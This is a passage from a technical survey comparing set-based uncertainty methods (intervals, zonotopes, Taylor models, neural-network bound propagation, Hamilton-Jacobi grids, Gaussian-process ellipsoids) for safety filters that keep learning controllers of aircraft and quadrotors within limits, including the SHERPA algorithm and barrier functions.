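*Affine arithmetic* gives every source of uncertainty its own symbol, which can take any value from −1 to 1. A quantity between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5*ε*, and subtracting it from itself gives exactly zero. Multiplication is harder because the format allows only linear terms. In the example above, *x* is 0.5 + 0.1*ε*, so *x*(1 − *x*) is 0.25 − 0.01*ε*², and the program replaces the square with a new, independent symbol. In the simplest version, this gives [0.24, 0.26], half as wide as the interval from the centred form.

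State variables that share such symbols form a *zonotope*, a set described by a centre and one vector, or *generator*, for each symbol. A square is a zonotope with two generators at right angles. To rotate it, the program rotates the generators, so after eight turns of 45° the square is back where it started and hasn't grown. The program still computes a box to check the limits, but it doesn't carry that box into the next step. An ellipsoid can also rotate without growing.

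Zonotopes suit the elevator task well because one symbol can represent the elevator's strength throughout the flight, which correctly keeps the strength constant in the prediction. If the starting state is known exactly, the possible states after any fixed sequence of commands lie on a straight line segment, which a zonotope with a single generator represents exactly.

Each new disturbance adds a generator. If a gust arrives at every time step, a minute of flight at ten steps a second adds 600 generators, and each one takes *n*² multiplications in every later step. Nonlinear operations add more generators. Programs therefore replace the smallest generators with a box from time to time, which brings back some wrapping. Allowing more generators limits the wrapping but requires more computation.

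A compromise that takes less computation is to keep a single box but turn its axes with the system. Revol compares several ways to do this, including Lohner's method, which recomputes the axes at every step and takes on the order of *n*³ operations each time. Keeping the same axes throughout takes *n*³ operations once and then *n*² per step, but Revol's bound on the widths is much weaker. Both bounds contain a factor that depends on how far the system's natural directions are from being perpendicular. This factor appears once in the bound for Lohner's method, but the bound for fixed axes is multiplied by it at every step.

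When Zhang used Lohner's method on the rotating square, the algorithm needed 85 boxes at every stage of the turn. With ordinary boxes, the number kept rising because the algorithm had to split more finely to offset the wrapping.

### Taylor models

A *Taylor model* describes a set by a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. It can follow curved relations that a zonotope has to cover with extra width. The number of possible terms rises steeply with the polynomial's order. In ten variables, it is 66 at order 2, 1,001 at order 4 and 43,758 at order 8, and the program needs one such polynomial for every state variable. At a fixed order, the number of terms grows polynomially with the number of variables. For order 4, doubling a large number of variables multiplies the number of terms by almost 16.

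Zhang, Walters and Xu (2021), in *Control Barrier Function Meets Interval Analysis*, used Taylor models inside a working controller. At every decision, the controller needs the lowest value of a polynomial over the predicted set. Finding this value exactly can be very hard, so it computes a guaranteed lower bound instead. For a simulated system with two state variables, this took about 0.018 seconds on average, of a 0.02-second control period. On a real palm-sized quadcopter with a linear six-variable model, it took 0.005 seconds, because the problem became linear. The form of the equations evidently mattered more than the number of variables. The quadcopter stayed within its limits at both 50 and 100 decisions a second, while a version without the safety margin broke them at 50.

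### Bounds for neural networks

If the model or the controller is a neural network, *linear bound propagation* keeps the linear relations between input and output. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive inputs and return zero otherwise. If a unit's input *x* lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between the lines 0 and (*x* + 1)/2. The best-known method, CROWN, encloses every unit between two such lines, then works backwards from the output to combine them into a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the whole network.

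For example, suppose a network has two such units with inputs *x* + 2 and *x* + 1, and it subtracts the second output from the first. For *x* between −1 and 1, the difference is always 1. Plain intervals give [−1, 3], but linear bounds give exactly 1 because the two *x* terms cancel.

CROWN needs more computation than plain intervals because it multiplies matrices together, while plain intervals only multiply a matrix by a vector. For a layer of 96 units feeding another of the same size, that is about 885,000 multiplications instead of 9,216 for each bound. CROWN's computation grows polynomially with network size, so it is practical for fairly large networks.

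### Hamilton-Jacobi grids

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works backwards from failure on a grid and also gives worst-case guarantees. At every grid point and time step, the program looks for the action that best avoids failure against the most harmful disturbance. The result is a worst-case version of the viability kernel, up to the accuracy of the grid, and it can have any shape. It involves no wrapping and doesn't depend on one particular backup.

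In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) notes that such grids are impractical for large systems because the resources they require grow exponentially with the number of variables. Goodall instead uses zonotopes to compute the set in which a linear backup controller can hold the system. Storing one four-byte number at each point of a grid with 25 divisions per variable takes less than 2 megabytes for the aircraft, but 381 terabytes for ten variables.

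When a box is split, the number of parts also grows exponentially with the number of variables, but the parts only have to cover the current uncertainty, not the whole state space, so there can be fewer per variable. The grid's advantage is that the controller only has to look up the results in flight, as long as its model doesn't change.

The table shows roughly how many multiplications one time step of a linear system takes, except in two rows. The row for Taylor models is for a single product of two polynomials, and the last row gives the number of grid points, each of which takes several operations.

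| Method | 4 variables | 10 variables | 72 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 32 | 200 | 10,368 |
| Lohner's method | a few hundred | a few thousand | about 1 million |
| Zonotope with 5*n* generators | 336 | 5,100 | 1.9 million |
| Taylor model of order 4, one product | 495 | 10,626 | 19 million |
| Boxes split into ten parts per variable | 320,000 | 2 trillion | over 10⁷⁶ |
| Hamilton-Jacobi grid, 25 divisions | 390,625 | 95 trillion | over 10¹⁰⁰ |

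For the aircraft, all these counts are small for a modern computer. The choice of method starts to matter at around ten variables.

### Why exact ranges are hard to compute

No fast method is likely to give exact ranges for large systems. *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017) states that computing the range of a polynomial over a box to within a fixed error is NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for it could also be used to solve a large class of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

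According to *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices* (2009), the problem remains NP-hard even for bilinear functions, whose terms each multiply one uncertain quantity by another, such as an uncertain coefficient by an uncertain state. Linear equations like the aircraft's can therefore lead to hard problems when their coefficients are intervals.

Suppose a matrix *A* with constant but uncertain entries takes the state from one step to the next, so that *A*² covers two steps and *A*³ covers three. *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (2016) reports that plain interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on *A*², but that computing exact bounds on *A*³ is NP-hard. The dependency problem is again the reason, because each entry of *A*² can be written with every uncertain coefficient appearing only once, while entries of *A*³ generally cannot.

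These results describe what happens as the number of variables grows. For any fixed number of variables, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the range of a polynomial as closely as the engineer likes, so the results don't rule out tight bounds for an aircraft model with four variables. For large systems, they suggest that any fast method will give loose bounds on at least some problems.

### Certifying a controller that shrinks uncertainty

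Harapanahalli and colleagues train a neural network controller that makes the system *contracting*, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially under a suitable measure of distance. A second network learns this measure. Uncertainty about the starting state then shrinks, so they only have to prove that the system contracts everywhere in a given region, and don't need to propagate boxes through time.

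For the ten-state quadrotor model, the region extends 10 metres from the centre along each axis, with speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5°. Linear bound propagation gives an interval for each entry of a 10 × 10 matrix, and the system contracts if every matrix within these intervals passes a test on its eigenvalues. Checking every combination of lower and upper ends would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, over 10³⁰. A theorem that Jiri Rohn published in 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

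They also split the region, but only along roll and pitch, with ten parts each. This gives 100 pieces, whereas splitting all ten variables would give ten billion. The training run took just under ten minutes on an RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card. In flight, the controller only evaluates its network twice per decision. They did not time any competing method, so the work shows that such a proof is feasible but not how much faster it is than other methods.

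The proof assumes that the equations are exactly right and that the trajectories stay inside the region. Some simulated flights left the region and the controller brought them back, but the guarantee does not cover them. Any change in the model also requires a new certification.

The number of tests still doubles with each added state variable, reaching about a million for 20 variables and a billion for 30. A much faster exact test is unlikely, because a closely related problem is strongly NP-hard. *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* (Ahmadi and Hall, 2018) proves this for the problem of deciding whether every matrix in an interval family is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues).

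### Reachable sets on a graphics processor

Shen and Chou's software, DiffReach, carries sets through time and is designed for graphics processors, which apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. Ordinary Taylor models don't suit this hardware well because the number of terms varies. DiffReach keeps only linear terms and, optionally, terms that multiply a state variable by time, so every set needs about *n*² numbers in arrays of fixed size. When a set passes through a neural network, linear bound propagation returns another linear Taylor model. Earlier tools converted the set to a box at this point and lost the relations between variables.

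All the tests of DiffReach ran on an RTX 4090, a more powerful card. They compared DiffReach with two other programs on 128 random starting boxes. The first comparison, with CROWN, used a neural network as the model. DiffReach was about 100 times as fast, and its sets were only slightly larger. The second, with *immrax*, the interval software described earlier, used the equations of a quadrotor. *immrax* was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its bounds were much looser, and up to 95% of its predictions overflowed to infinity. Cutting each starting box into 64 pieces still left its bounds loose.

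For larger systems, they compared their sets with 100,000 sampled trajectories. Sampling misses some extreme states, so the ratios below somewhat overstate how loose the sets are. Each calculation covers 100 time steps.

| System | State variables | Run time | Width relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 0.20 s | 1.37 (average over positions) |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 0.05 s | 1.75 and 1.96 (position of the tip) |
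| Ten-joint arm, 512 pieces | 40 | 0.39 s | 1.53 and 1.44 |

The computation for a single quadrotor with 12 variables took 0.14 seconds, so six times as many variables took only about 40% longer. But the six quadrotors are an easy case because only a weak spring-like force connects them. In the arm, every joint affects the position of the tip, and the bounds are looser even though the system has fewer variables.

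Shen and Chou also used DiffReach to plan the motion of a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped object. The planner ran about ten times a second, which is the rate the elevator controller needs. Its guarantee applies to the learned model of the object, and the real object may behave differently.

### Which costs still grow exponentially

Graphics processors help most with computations whose run time grows polynomially, and with moderate amounts of splitting. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, cutting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the predicted set by 70%, while the run time rose from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor that handles one piece at a time, the run time would have risen about eightfold. A controller with a desktop graphics card can now compute linear bounds at every decision for systems with a few dozen variables, but most small drones can't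 carry such a card.

Some methods still take exponentially more computing time as variables are added. With a thousand times the computing power, an engineer could add about ten variables to a method whose computing time doubles with each variable, such as the eigenvalue tests for contraction. The same increase would allow only three more variables if each is split into ten parts, and two if each is split into 25. A practical alternative is to split only the few variables that cause most of the excess width in the bounds, such as the roll and pitch angles of a quadrotor.

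Faster hardware also doesn't stop bounds from growing over time. In Shen and Chou's tests of a quadrotor with a neural network controller, the median volume of the predicted set was 1.9 times that of the sampled set over the original horizon and 18.6 times over one five times as long. The 18.6 figure excludes the 42% of cases in which the bounds became infinite. Splitting into eight pieces along roll, pitch and yaw reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the infinite cases to 24%. A controller that measures its state before every decision can start from a small box each time, so its bounds only have to stay tight until the backup brings the machine to safety.

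## Filtering a learner's actions with interval predictions

A filter can approve an action only if it has a backup for every state the action might lead to. Engineers designed the backup for fighter jets in advance, but a damaged aircraft or a new kind of robot may not have one. A group at Delft therefore let the controller search for backups while it was running, and used interval predictions to test them.

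### How SHERPA checks an action

*SHERPA* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm. The algorithm needs an interval bounding model and a sensor that warns of fatal states within a limited range. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues point out in the journal version, *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2018), that it doesn't need a safety function covering the whole state space. Whenever the sensor gives no warning, SHERPA marks every state within the sensor's range as safe.

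Pollack (2019), in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Primary Flight Control*, describes how the algorithm handles each decision:

1. The learner proposes an action. SHERPA computes the box of possible next states and checks that it lies entirely among the states marked safe.
2. Starting from that box, SHERPA tries a random sequence of further actions and propagates the box through it. The sequence counts as a backup if every box along the way stays among the safe states and every state in the last box is close to one the machine has already visited. An equilibrium, where the machine can rest, also works as a destination.
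3. If SHERPA finds a backup, it lets the action through and stores the backup.
4. If it finds none within a set number of attempts, it tries a different action and searches again.
5. If every action fails, it carries out the backup it stored earlier.

The stored backup works from every state in the box, so it works from whichever one the machine reaches. The weak point is the definition of "close", which the engineer sets by choosing a *reaching interval*, the largest allowed difference from a visited state in each variable. The machine once left the visited state safely, but a state slightly further along may already be lead-to-fatal. Pollack notes that a narrow reaching interval makes backups hard to find, while a wide one lets them carry the machine too far from familiar states.

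Model uncertainty also makes backups harder to find. In the Delft quadrotor task, pitching the quadrotor accelerates it by between 0.24 and 0.6 metres per second squared. If it is flying at 0.6 metres per second and brakes for 2.5 seconds, the weakest braking stops it after 0.75 metres, while the strongest leaves it flying backwards at 0.9 metres per second. Both outcomes may be far from any wall, but the speed interval is now 0.9 metres per second wide. If the reaching interval is 0.1 metres per second either way, one visited state can cover only 0.2 metres per second of that range. Early in the exploration, when there are few visited states to cover the box together, a backup could brake for only about half a second before the speed interval became too wide.

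### A search that fails with an exact model

SHERPA avoided the dangerous states in a simplified quadrotor simulation, but its designers found it insufficient for systems with more complex dynamics. Pollack's tests suggest that its search was a large part of this problem.

Pollack simulated a chain of three masses joined by springs and dampers, with a separate force acting on each mass. The learner had to make the outermost mass follow a moving target without crossing a limit. To see how well SHERPA could do at best, Pollack gave it the exact model, so the predicted boxes had no width. Even so, only 2 of 10 trials lasted the full 20 seconds. SHERPA kept running out of attempts and taking over, although the learner had already found the optimal control law. Its interventions often caused the unsafe behaviour. With a single mass, SHERPA could verify the learner's actions for nearly a whole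 trial.

The number of possible backups helps to explain the difference. Each backup consisted of up to three blocks of constant force, with five force levels for each mass, which gives 125 full-length sequences for one mass and almost two million for three. For each action it considered, SHERPA tried up to 30 randomly chosen sequences, which is at most 24% of the possibilities for one mass but only about 0.0015% for three. These shares are not success rates, because many different sequences may work as backups.

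### Ranking a few manoeuvres

OptiSHERPA, which Mannucci and colleagues presented in the 2018 paper, replaces the search with a ranking. It predicts the boxes for a fixed number of action sequences, including the learner's own, scores each one, and applies the first action of the best sequence.

According to Pollack, the score depends on whether the sensor gives a warning. If there is no warning, OptiSHERPA measures how far the centre of each predicted box is from a known state, adds a fraction of the box's width and sums the results over the sequence. Low totals are best, so the ranking favours familiar states and narrow boxes. If there is a warning, it uses regions that the engineer has weighted by risk. It multiplies the boxes' overlap with each region by that region's weight and picks the sequence with the lowest sum.

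OptiSHERPA ranks sequences of actions, so it can always select one, even when none meets SHERPA's conditions. But the top-ranked sequence may not be a backup, so OptiSHERPA lacks SHERPA's guarantee that the machine can always return to familiar states. Mannucci and colleagues demonstrated OptiSHERPA on a simulated aircraft that had to control its altitude.

The ranking also takes much less computation. With Pollack's settings, SHERPA could try up to 300 backups of 60 time steps at each decision, or 18,000 interval steps. OptiSHERPA evaluated 20 sequences, or 1,200 interval steps, normally only every tenth time step. On average, this is 1/150 of SHERPA's maximum computation.

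### Computing the predictions before the flight

In the 2016 paper with the elevator task, Mannucci and colleagues did the interval calculations before the flight instead of during it. They cut the range of each state variable into equal parts, which divides the state space into boxes called *tiles*. The quadrotor has four variables with 20 parts each, and three pitch settings, which gives 480,000 tiles. The aircraft has four variables with 25 parts each, which gives 390,625.

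For each tile and action, a program computes the box of possible states one time step later and links the tile to every tile the box touches. If part of the box lies outside the tiling, the program removes that action from the tile. The result is a *transition graph*. During flight, the controller only has to follow the links to predict the outcome of a command. It considers commands that repeat one action for three to five time steps, which gives 12 candidates for the aircraft and 15 for the quadrotor.

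Building the aircraft's graph takes about 1.6 million interval steps. If each step took 48 microseconds, as a small function did in *immrax*, building the graph would take about 75 seconds. But the number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the size of a Hamilton-Jacobi grid.

The controller then compares the candidates' final sets of tiles, using one of two scores. The *operative metric* gives every tile a value based on what the sensor has observed:

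- 1 if the machine has visited the tile
- 0 if the whole tile was within range of the sensor when it gave no warning
- −100 if nothing is known about the tile
- −1,000,000 if any part of the tile was within range during a warning and the tile was still unknown

A set's score is the average value of its tiles, and the controller chooses the set with the highest score. One possibly fatal tile among 1,000 safe ones gives a score of about −1,000, which is lower than the score of a set of entirely unknown tiles. The controller will still choose such a set if all the other candidates score lower.

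The *proximity metric* rewards staying near visited tiles. Each tile *v* has a position number *v*ᵢ along each variable *i*, and the engineer gives each variable a weight *ρ*ᵢ. The metric has three parts:

- distance between two tiles: *d*(*v*, *w*) = √(Σᵢ (*ρ*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ))²)
- proximity of one tile: *p*(*v*) = −min *d*(*v*, *w*), taken over all visited tiles *w*
- proximity of a set *C* with centre *c*: *p*(*C*) = *p*(*c*) − *η* max *d*(*c*, *v*), taken over all tiles *v* in *C*

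The factor *η*, which is less than 1, sets the penalty for uncertain predictions. For the quadrotor, *η* is 0.3 and the weights are 5 for each position coordinate, 2 for speed and 1 for heading and pitch. Suppose the centre of a predicted set is one tile away from the nearest visited tile in *x* and two tiles away in speed, and the furthest tile in the set is one tile from the centre in *y*. The score is then −√(5² + 4²) − 0.3 × 5, or about −7.9. The score doesn't measure danger, so the controller has to check for fatal tiles separately.

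A quadrotor run counted as complete after 150 seconds without a failure, and an aircraft run after 60 seconds.

| Task | Metric | Runs completed | Mean duration | Mean duration with random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Operative | 100% | 150 s | 9.65 s |
| Quadrotor | Proximity | 44% | 80.5 s | 9.65 s |
| Aircraft | Operative | 15.7% | 15.4 s | 6 s |
| Aircraft | Proximity | 22% | 35 s | 6 s |

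With the proximity metric, some quadrotors began turning early and flew in circles for the rest of the run. They were safe but explored almost nothing. In a typical aircraft run with the operative metric, the controller let the aircraft sink because its predictions, which covered at most half a second, showed no danger. After about 13.5 seconds every candidate was unsafe, so the controller chose actions at random and soon failed. Neither metric checks whether a backup exists, so neither can reliably keep the aircraft out of lead-to-fatal states.

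The size of the tiles probably made this worse. An aircraft tile covers 3.6° of pitch and 1.08° of angle of attack, and all states in a tile share one prediction. The flight path is therefore uncertain by 4.68° before the aircraft has moved, so the rate of climb is uncertain by about 25 feet per second. A tile also covers 7.2° per second of pitch rate, but the largest elevator deflection changes the pitch rate by less than 0.05° per second in one time step. In most tiles, the graph probably predicts the same next tiles for all four deflections. The 5% uncertainty about the elevator, which was the reason for using intervals, is about a twentieth of that change.

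Pollack describes a later variant, also from Delft, that does look for lead-to-fatal states. A program takes a graph of tiles and actions and deletes every tile that has no safe action left, along with all actions that might lead to it. This can leave other tiles without a safe action, so the program repeats this until nothing changes. In flight, the filter only has to look up whether an action is still in the graph. If the model changes, the graph has to be rebuilt.

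### What took three hours

SHERPA and its variants assume that the engineer knows the bounds. De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen (2022) removed this assumption in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns*. Their program fits a linear model to data while the learner is running and derives an interval for each coefficient from the residuals. They also trained the learner in stages of increasing difficulty.

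The filter can't work until there is a first model. In the test with a chain of three masses, getting that model took 5.8 seconds. De Buysscher and colleagues call this delay a major drawback, because the system can easily enter a fatal state during that time. To protect the system until the filter starts, an engineer would need rough bounds beforehand or a controller already known to be safe.

They then applied the method to a simulated quadrotor with eight state variables, counting roll or pitch angles beyond 30° as fatal. The unfiltered learner crossed these limits, but the filtered one stayed within them in the runs they show. When the filter had to protect both roll and pitch, 40 seconds of simulated flight took over three hours on a 2013 laptop, at least 270 times slower than real time. De Buysscher and colleagues attribute this to the search for backups, which gained six dimensions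 when pitch was added. They had already improved the search by varying the learner's current policy instead of picking random actions.

They report only the total time, but a rough calculation supports their explanation. If an interval step took the same 48 microseconds as before, three hours would allow 225 million steps, or more than five million per second of flight. Checking one fixed 60-step backup a hundred times a second takes only 6,000 steps per second of flight. Most of the time must therefore have gone into trying many candidates, or into other work around the interval calculation.

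Pollack's settings allow a more detailed estimate for the three masses:

| Work for one decision | Amount |
|---|---|
| Propagating one backup of 60 steps | about 4,300 multiplications |
| Propagating all 300 candidates | about 1.3 million multiplications |
| Comparing their final boxes with 200 visited states | 60,000 comparisons in six variables |
| Propagating every possible full-length backup for one action | about 8.4 billion multiplications |

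At a billion multiplications a second, one backup takes about four microseconds and all 300 take just over a millisecond. The time step in Pollack's simulation was 10 milliseconds, so a well-written program could probably finish this search within one step. An exhaustive search would take several seconds. The list of visited states also adds significant work as it grows, so Pollack stored only every tenth state.

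Intervals affect the search indirectly. Wider boxes make more candidates fail, so the filter has to try more of them. De Buysscher and colleagues found that the filter's interventions can then lead to further interventions. Their program adds small random variations to the learner's actions because it needs varied data to fit the model. When the filter replaces an action, that variation is lost, so the model becomes less certain and backups become harder to find.

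Replacing intervals with another kind of set, such as the ellipsoids Nunes tested against them in 2019, changes how much computation each step takes and what share of candidate actions pass, but the filter still has to find a backup.

### Planning for the worst reward

A planner can also use interval predictions to choose actions directly. Leurent and colleagues tested such a planner in a simulated roundabout in 2019. For each plan, it predicts a sequence of boxes and adds up the lowest reward in each box, usually giving later rewards less weight. It then picks the plan with the highest total.

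This total can't be higher than the plan's true worst case, because the real trajectory passes through every box, but it may be much lower. Suppose another car causes trouble in the first second only if its driver is fast, and in the third second only if the driver is slow. The planner subtracts for both, even though no driver is both fast and slow. The boxes don't record which states belong to the same driver, so this is another form of the dependency problem.

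The planner needs one interval prediction per plan, however many values the uncertain parameters could take, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. When every plan could end in a collision, the planner picks the least bad one, whereas a filter such as SHERPA would use its stored backup.

### Barrier functions with interval bounds

With a *control barrier function*, the filter does not have to search through action sequences. The function *b* depends on the state and is positive or zero in a safe region and negative outside it. The filter allows an action only if *b* falls no faster than *kb*, where *k* is a positive constant (*ḃ* ≥ −*kb*). For example, let *b* be the distance below an altitude limit and *k* be 1 per second. An aircraft 20 feet below the limit may climb at up to 20 feet per second, and one 5 feet below it at up to 5 feet per second. If the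 learner's action breaks the rule, the filter picks the closest action that satisfies it.

A digital controller keeps applying each action until its next decision, so the barrier condition has to hold for the whole control period. Zhang, Walters and Xu used interval Taylor models for this in 2021. Their controller encloses all the states the system could pass through during the period, then computes a guaranteed lower bound on the barrier condition over that set. The method was fast enough for a real quadcopter.

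A suitable function can be hard to find. In the elevator task, moving the elevator doesn't change the rate of climb immediately, so the simple altitude rule can't be used to separate good deflections from bad ones. The function must also include pitch and angle of attack. Even then, it may restrict the controller too much. Yun and colleagues tested a barrier filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay below a ceiling while following a loop that went above it. The filter could adjust thrust but not rotation. All 10,000 test episodes were safe, but the typical position error was 3.71 metres, compared with 0.59 metres for their own method.

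### A learned backup instead of a search

That method, PS2-RL (2026), also uses a barrier condition but derives it from a backup policy. The engineer first designs a simple controller that provably keeps the system inside a small region, such as one around hovering. A second policy then learns to reach this region as quickly as possible without failing. Training this policy took 14 minutes for a wheeled vehicle and about 40 minutes for the quadrotor.

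The learned backup policy needs no separate safety proof, because the filter simulates it from the current state before every decision. The filter uses this one simulation to calculate how changing the current action would affect the backup's safety. It then picks the action closest to the learner's among those that keep the backup working. For the quadrotor, this means choosing four numbers subject to 110 inequalities, or 312 when there are two walls and a ceiling.

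Each decision took 0.34 milliseconds for the vehicle, 0.62 for the quadrotor with a ceiling and 0.82 with the walls added. All the test episodes were safe. The filter has to stay on after training. When Yun and colleagues removed it from a trained quadrotor controller, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes.

These times can't be fairly compared with the three hours in 2022, because PS2-RL ran on a data-centre graphics processor instead of a 2013 laptop and doesn't account for model uncertainty. Yun and colleagues leave model uncertainty and tests on real machines to future work. Much of the time saved comes from simulating a single backup learned in advance, which an interval method could also do.

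An interval version would propagate a box through the simulated backup, which has about 100 time steps for the quadrotor. An interval evaluation takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary one, so this should remain fast. Keeping the box small would be harder. The whole box has to end inside the region where the simple controller takes over, and in the version with walls that region is only about 1.2 metres wide and 1 metre high. The backup policy also reacts to the state, so plain intervals would make the box grow, and tighter methods such as linear bound propagation would slow each decision.

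## Replacing intervals with Gaussian-process ellipsoids

An interval filter needs bounds, but some quantities, such as the forces on a damaged wing, have no published bounds. A controller can learn them from its own flight data. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) does this with a Gaussian process and carries the uncertainty through time as ellipsoids. Nunes later compared this method with intervals on the elevator task.

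### A known model plus a learned error

Koller and colleagues split the dynamics into two parts:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *h*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ) + *g*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ)

The engineer writes down a prior model, *h*, which may be textbook equations with a slightly wrong mass. The function *g* is the error in *h*. After each action, the controller subtracts the prediction of *h* from the measured state to get one noisy measurement of *g*. For the aircraft, *h* could be the four linear equations, and *g* would then include the drop in lift near stall.

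To fit a Gaussian process to these measurements, the engineer chooses a *kernel* *k*(*z*, *z*′). This function specifies how closely the values of *g* at two inputs are related, where an input *z* is a state together with an action. With a typical kernel, nearby inputs have a value close to 1 and distant ones a value close to 0. The model then gives a mean and a variance at every input:

- mean: *μ*(*z*) = *k*(*z*)ᵀ(*K* + *λ*²*I*)⁻¹*y*
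- variance: *σ*²(*z*) = *k*(*z*, *z*) − *k*(*z*)ᵀ(*K* + *λ*²*I*)⁻¹*k*(*z*)

Here *y* lists the measured errors, *λ* is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and *I* is the identity matrix. The vector *k*(*z*) contains the kernel values between *z* and each data point, and the matrix *K* contains those between the data points. Each state variable has its own Gaussian process.

Suppose we have a single measurement, *y* = 0.5, with *λ* = 0.1. At the measured input, the mean is 0.495 and the standard deviation is 0.1. At an input whose kernel value with the measured one is 0.8, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.61. Far from the measured input, the mean returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the prediction there is the prior model with a wide margin.

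The measured values *y* don't appear in the formula for the variance. The controller can therefore work out how much it would learn from an action before trying it, which is useful for exploration. But for the same reason, surprising measurements don't widen the margin if the kernel is fixed.

### From a standard deviation to a bound

A safety check needs a limit on the error, and a standard deviation alone doesn't provide one. Koller and colleagues use a result from earlier work by Berkenkamp and others. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true error lies between *μ*(*z*) − *βσ*(*z*) and *μ*(*z*) + *βσ*(*z*) for every input and every state variable at once, if

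*β* = *B* + 4*λ*√(*γ* + 1 + ln(1/*δ*))

The quantity *γ* is the most information that a given number of measurements could give about *g*. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method approximates it. For many common kernels, *γ* grows more slowly than the number of measurements.

The result assumes that *g* is a weighted sum of kernel functions and that *B* is at least as large as the *norm* of that sum, which measures how large and how rough *g* is. If two inputs have a kernel value of 0.9, a function that equals 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, but a function that drops from 1 at one input to −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.47. So *B* limits how abruptly the unknown error can change, much as a Lipschitz constant does, and the guarantee no longer holds if the engineer sets *B* too low.

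The choice of *B* can matter far more than the choice of *δ*. With *B* = 1, *λ* = 0.1, *γ* = 20 and a 1% chance of error, *β* is about 3.0. Cutting the chance of error to 0.01% raises *β* only to 3.2, but doubling *B* raises it to 4.0. An engineer can therefore make the chance of error very small without increasing *β* much, but the result still depends on *B*, which is harder to determine than a 5% tolerance.

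Koller and colleagues set *β* to 2 in their experiments because the theoretical value can be very conservative. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of the possible values for a single Gaussian prediction. This coverage is much weaker than a bound that holds everywhere at once, so the experiments test the algorithm but not its formal guarantee.

### Moving an ellipsoid forward one step

An ellipsoid with centre *p* and shape matrix *Q* contains every state *x* for which (*x* − *p*)ᵀ*Q*⁻¹(*x* − *p*) ≤ 1. Given an ellipsoid that contains the current state and an action *u*, the controller computes the next ellipsoid in four steps:

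1. It replaces *h* with its linear approximation around *p*, with slope matrix *A*, and treats the learned mean as constant. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so this step gives a centre of *h*(*p*, *u*) + *μ*(*p*, *u*) and a shape matrix of *AQA*ᵀ, with no excess.
2. It bounds everything the linear approximation leaves out. If *l* is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of *Q*, the remainder in each state variable is at most *d* = *βσ*(*p*, *u*) + ½*L*₁*l*² + *L*₂*l*. The constant *L*₁ limits how fast the slope of *h* changes, and *L*₂ is a Lipschitz constant for *g*.
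3. These limits form a box with half-widths *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. The controller encloses it in an ellipsoid with shape matrix *n*·diag(*d*₁², …, *d*ₙ²).
4. It adds the two ellipsoids. The exact sum is generally not an ellipsoid, but for every positive *c* the ellipsoid with shape matrix (1 + 1/*c*)*Q*₁ + (1 + *c*)*Q*₂ contains it. The choice *c* = √(tr *Q*₁ / tr *Q*₂) gives the smallest trace, which is the sum of the squared half-widths.

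In a small example, the system has two state variables, the prior model only rotates the state, and *βσ* = 0.01, *L*₁ = 0.5 and *L*₂ = 0.2. If the starting state is known exactly, the first ellipsoid is a circle of radius 0.014, and the next four have radii of 0.032, 0.056, 0.087 and 0.129. The fifth radius is nine times the first, even though the data are equally good at every step. Without the *L*₂ term, the fifth radius would be 0.073, so a good part of the growth comes from the Lipschitz constant rather than the Gaussian process.

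*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, an extended version of the work by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, gives a second scheme that removes that term. This scheme also linearises the learned mean, so it needs Lipschitz constants only for functions the controller already has, which are *σ* and the slopes of *h* and *μ*. An optimiser can search for these constants, whereas the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function would be a further assumption.

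Feedback also keeps the ellipsoids small. If the planned action includes a correction *K*(*x* − *p*), with *K* now a matrix of feedback gains, the matrix in the first step becomes *A* + *BK*, where *B* here describes the effect of the action. A good choice of *K* pulls the states towards the centre. The remainder must then also cover the changes in the action. Koller and colleagues fixed *K* in advance because optimising it during planning seemed numerically difficult and computationally demanding.

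### Where the probability enters

Only the learned bound in this calculation is probabilistic. With probability 1 − *δ*, the true error lies within the bound everywhere. In that case every later ellipsoid contains the true state, so the risk doesn't add up from step to step. Koller and colleagues define safety as staying within all limits for the entire run with probability at least 1 − *δ*, which is stronger than requiring that probability separately at each time step.

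After the bound is learned, the rest of the calculation assumes the worst case. At each step, the ellipsoid has to cover the most harmful error within the bound, even if the errors at successive steps would partly cancel. The calculation also lets *g*, a fixed function, take different values on different visits to the same state. Interval propagation has the same weakness when it lets a fixed elevator strength vary during a flight.

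For each state variable, the learned bound *μ* ± *βσ* is an interval, so an engineer could pass it to an interval or zonotope program instead of using an ellipsoid. Learning the bounds and choosing a shape to represent them are separate decisions, each with its own computational requirements.

### What the shape costs and saves

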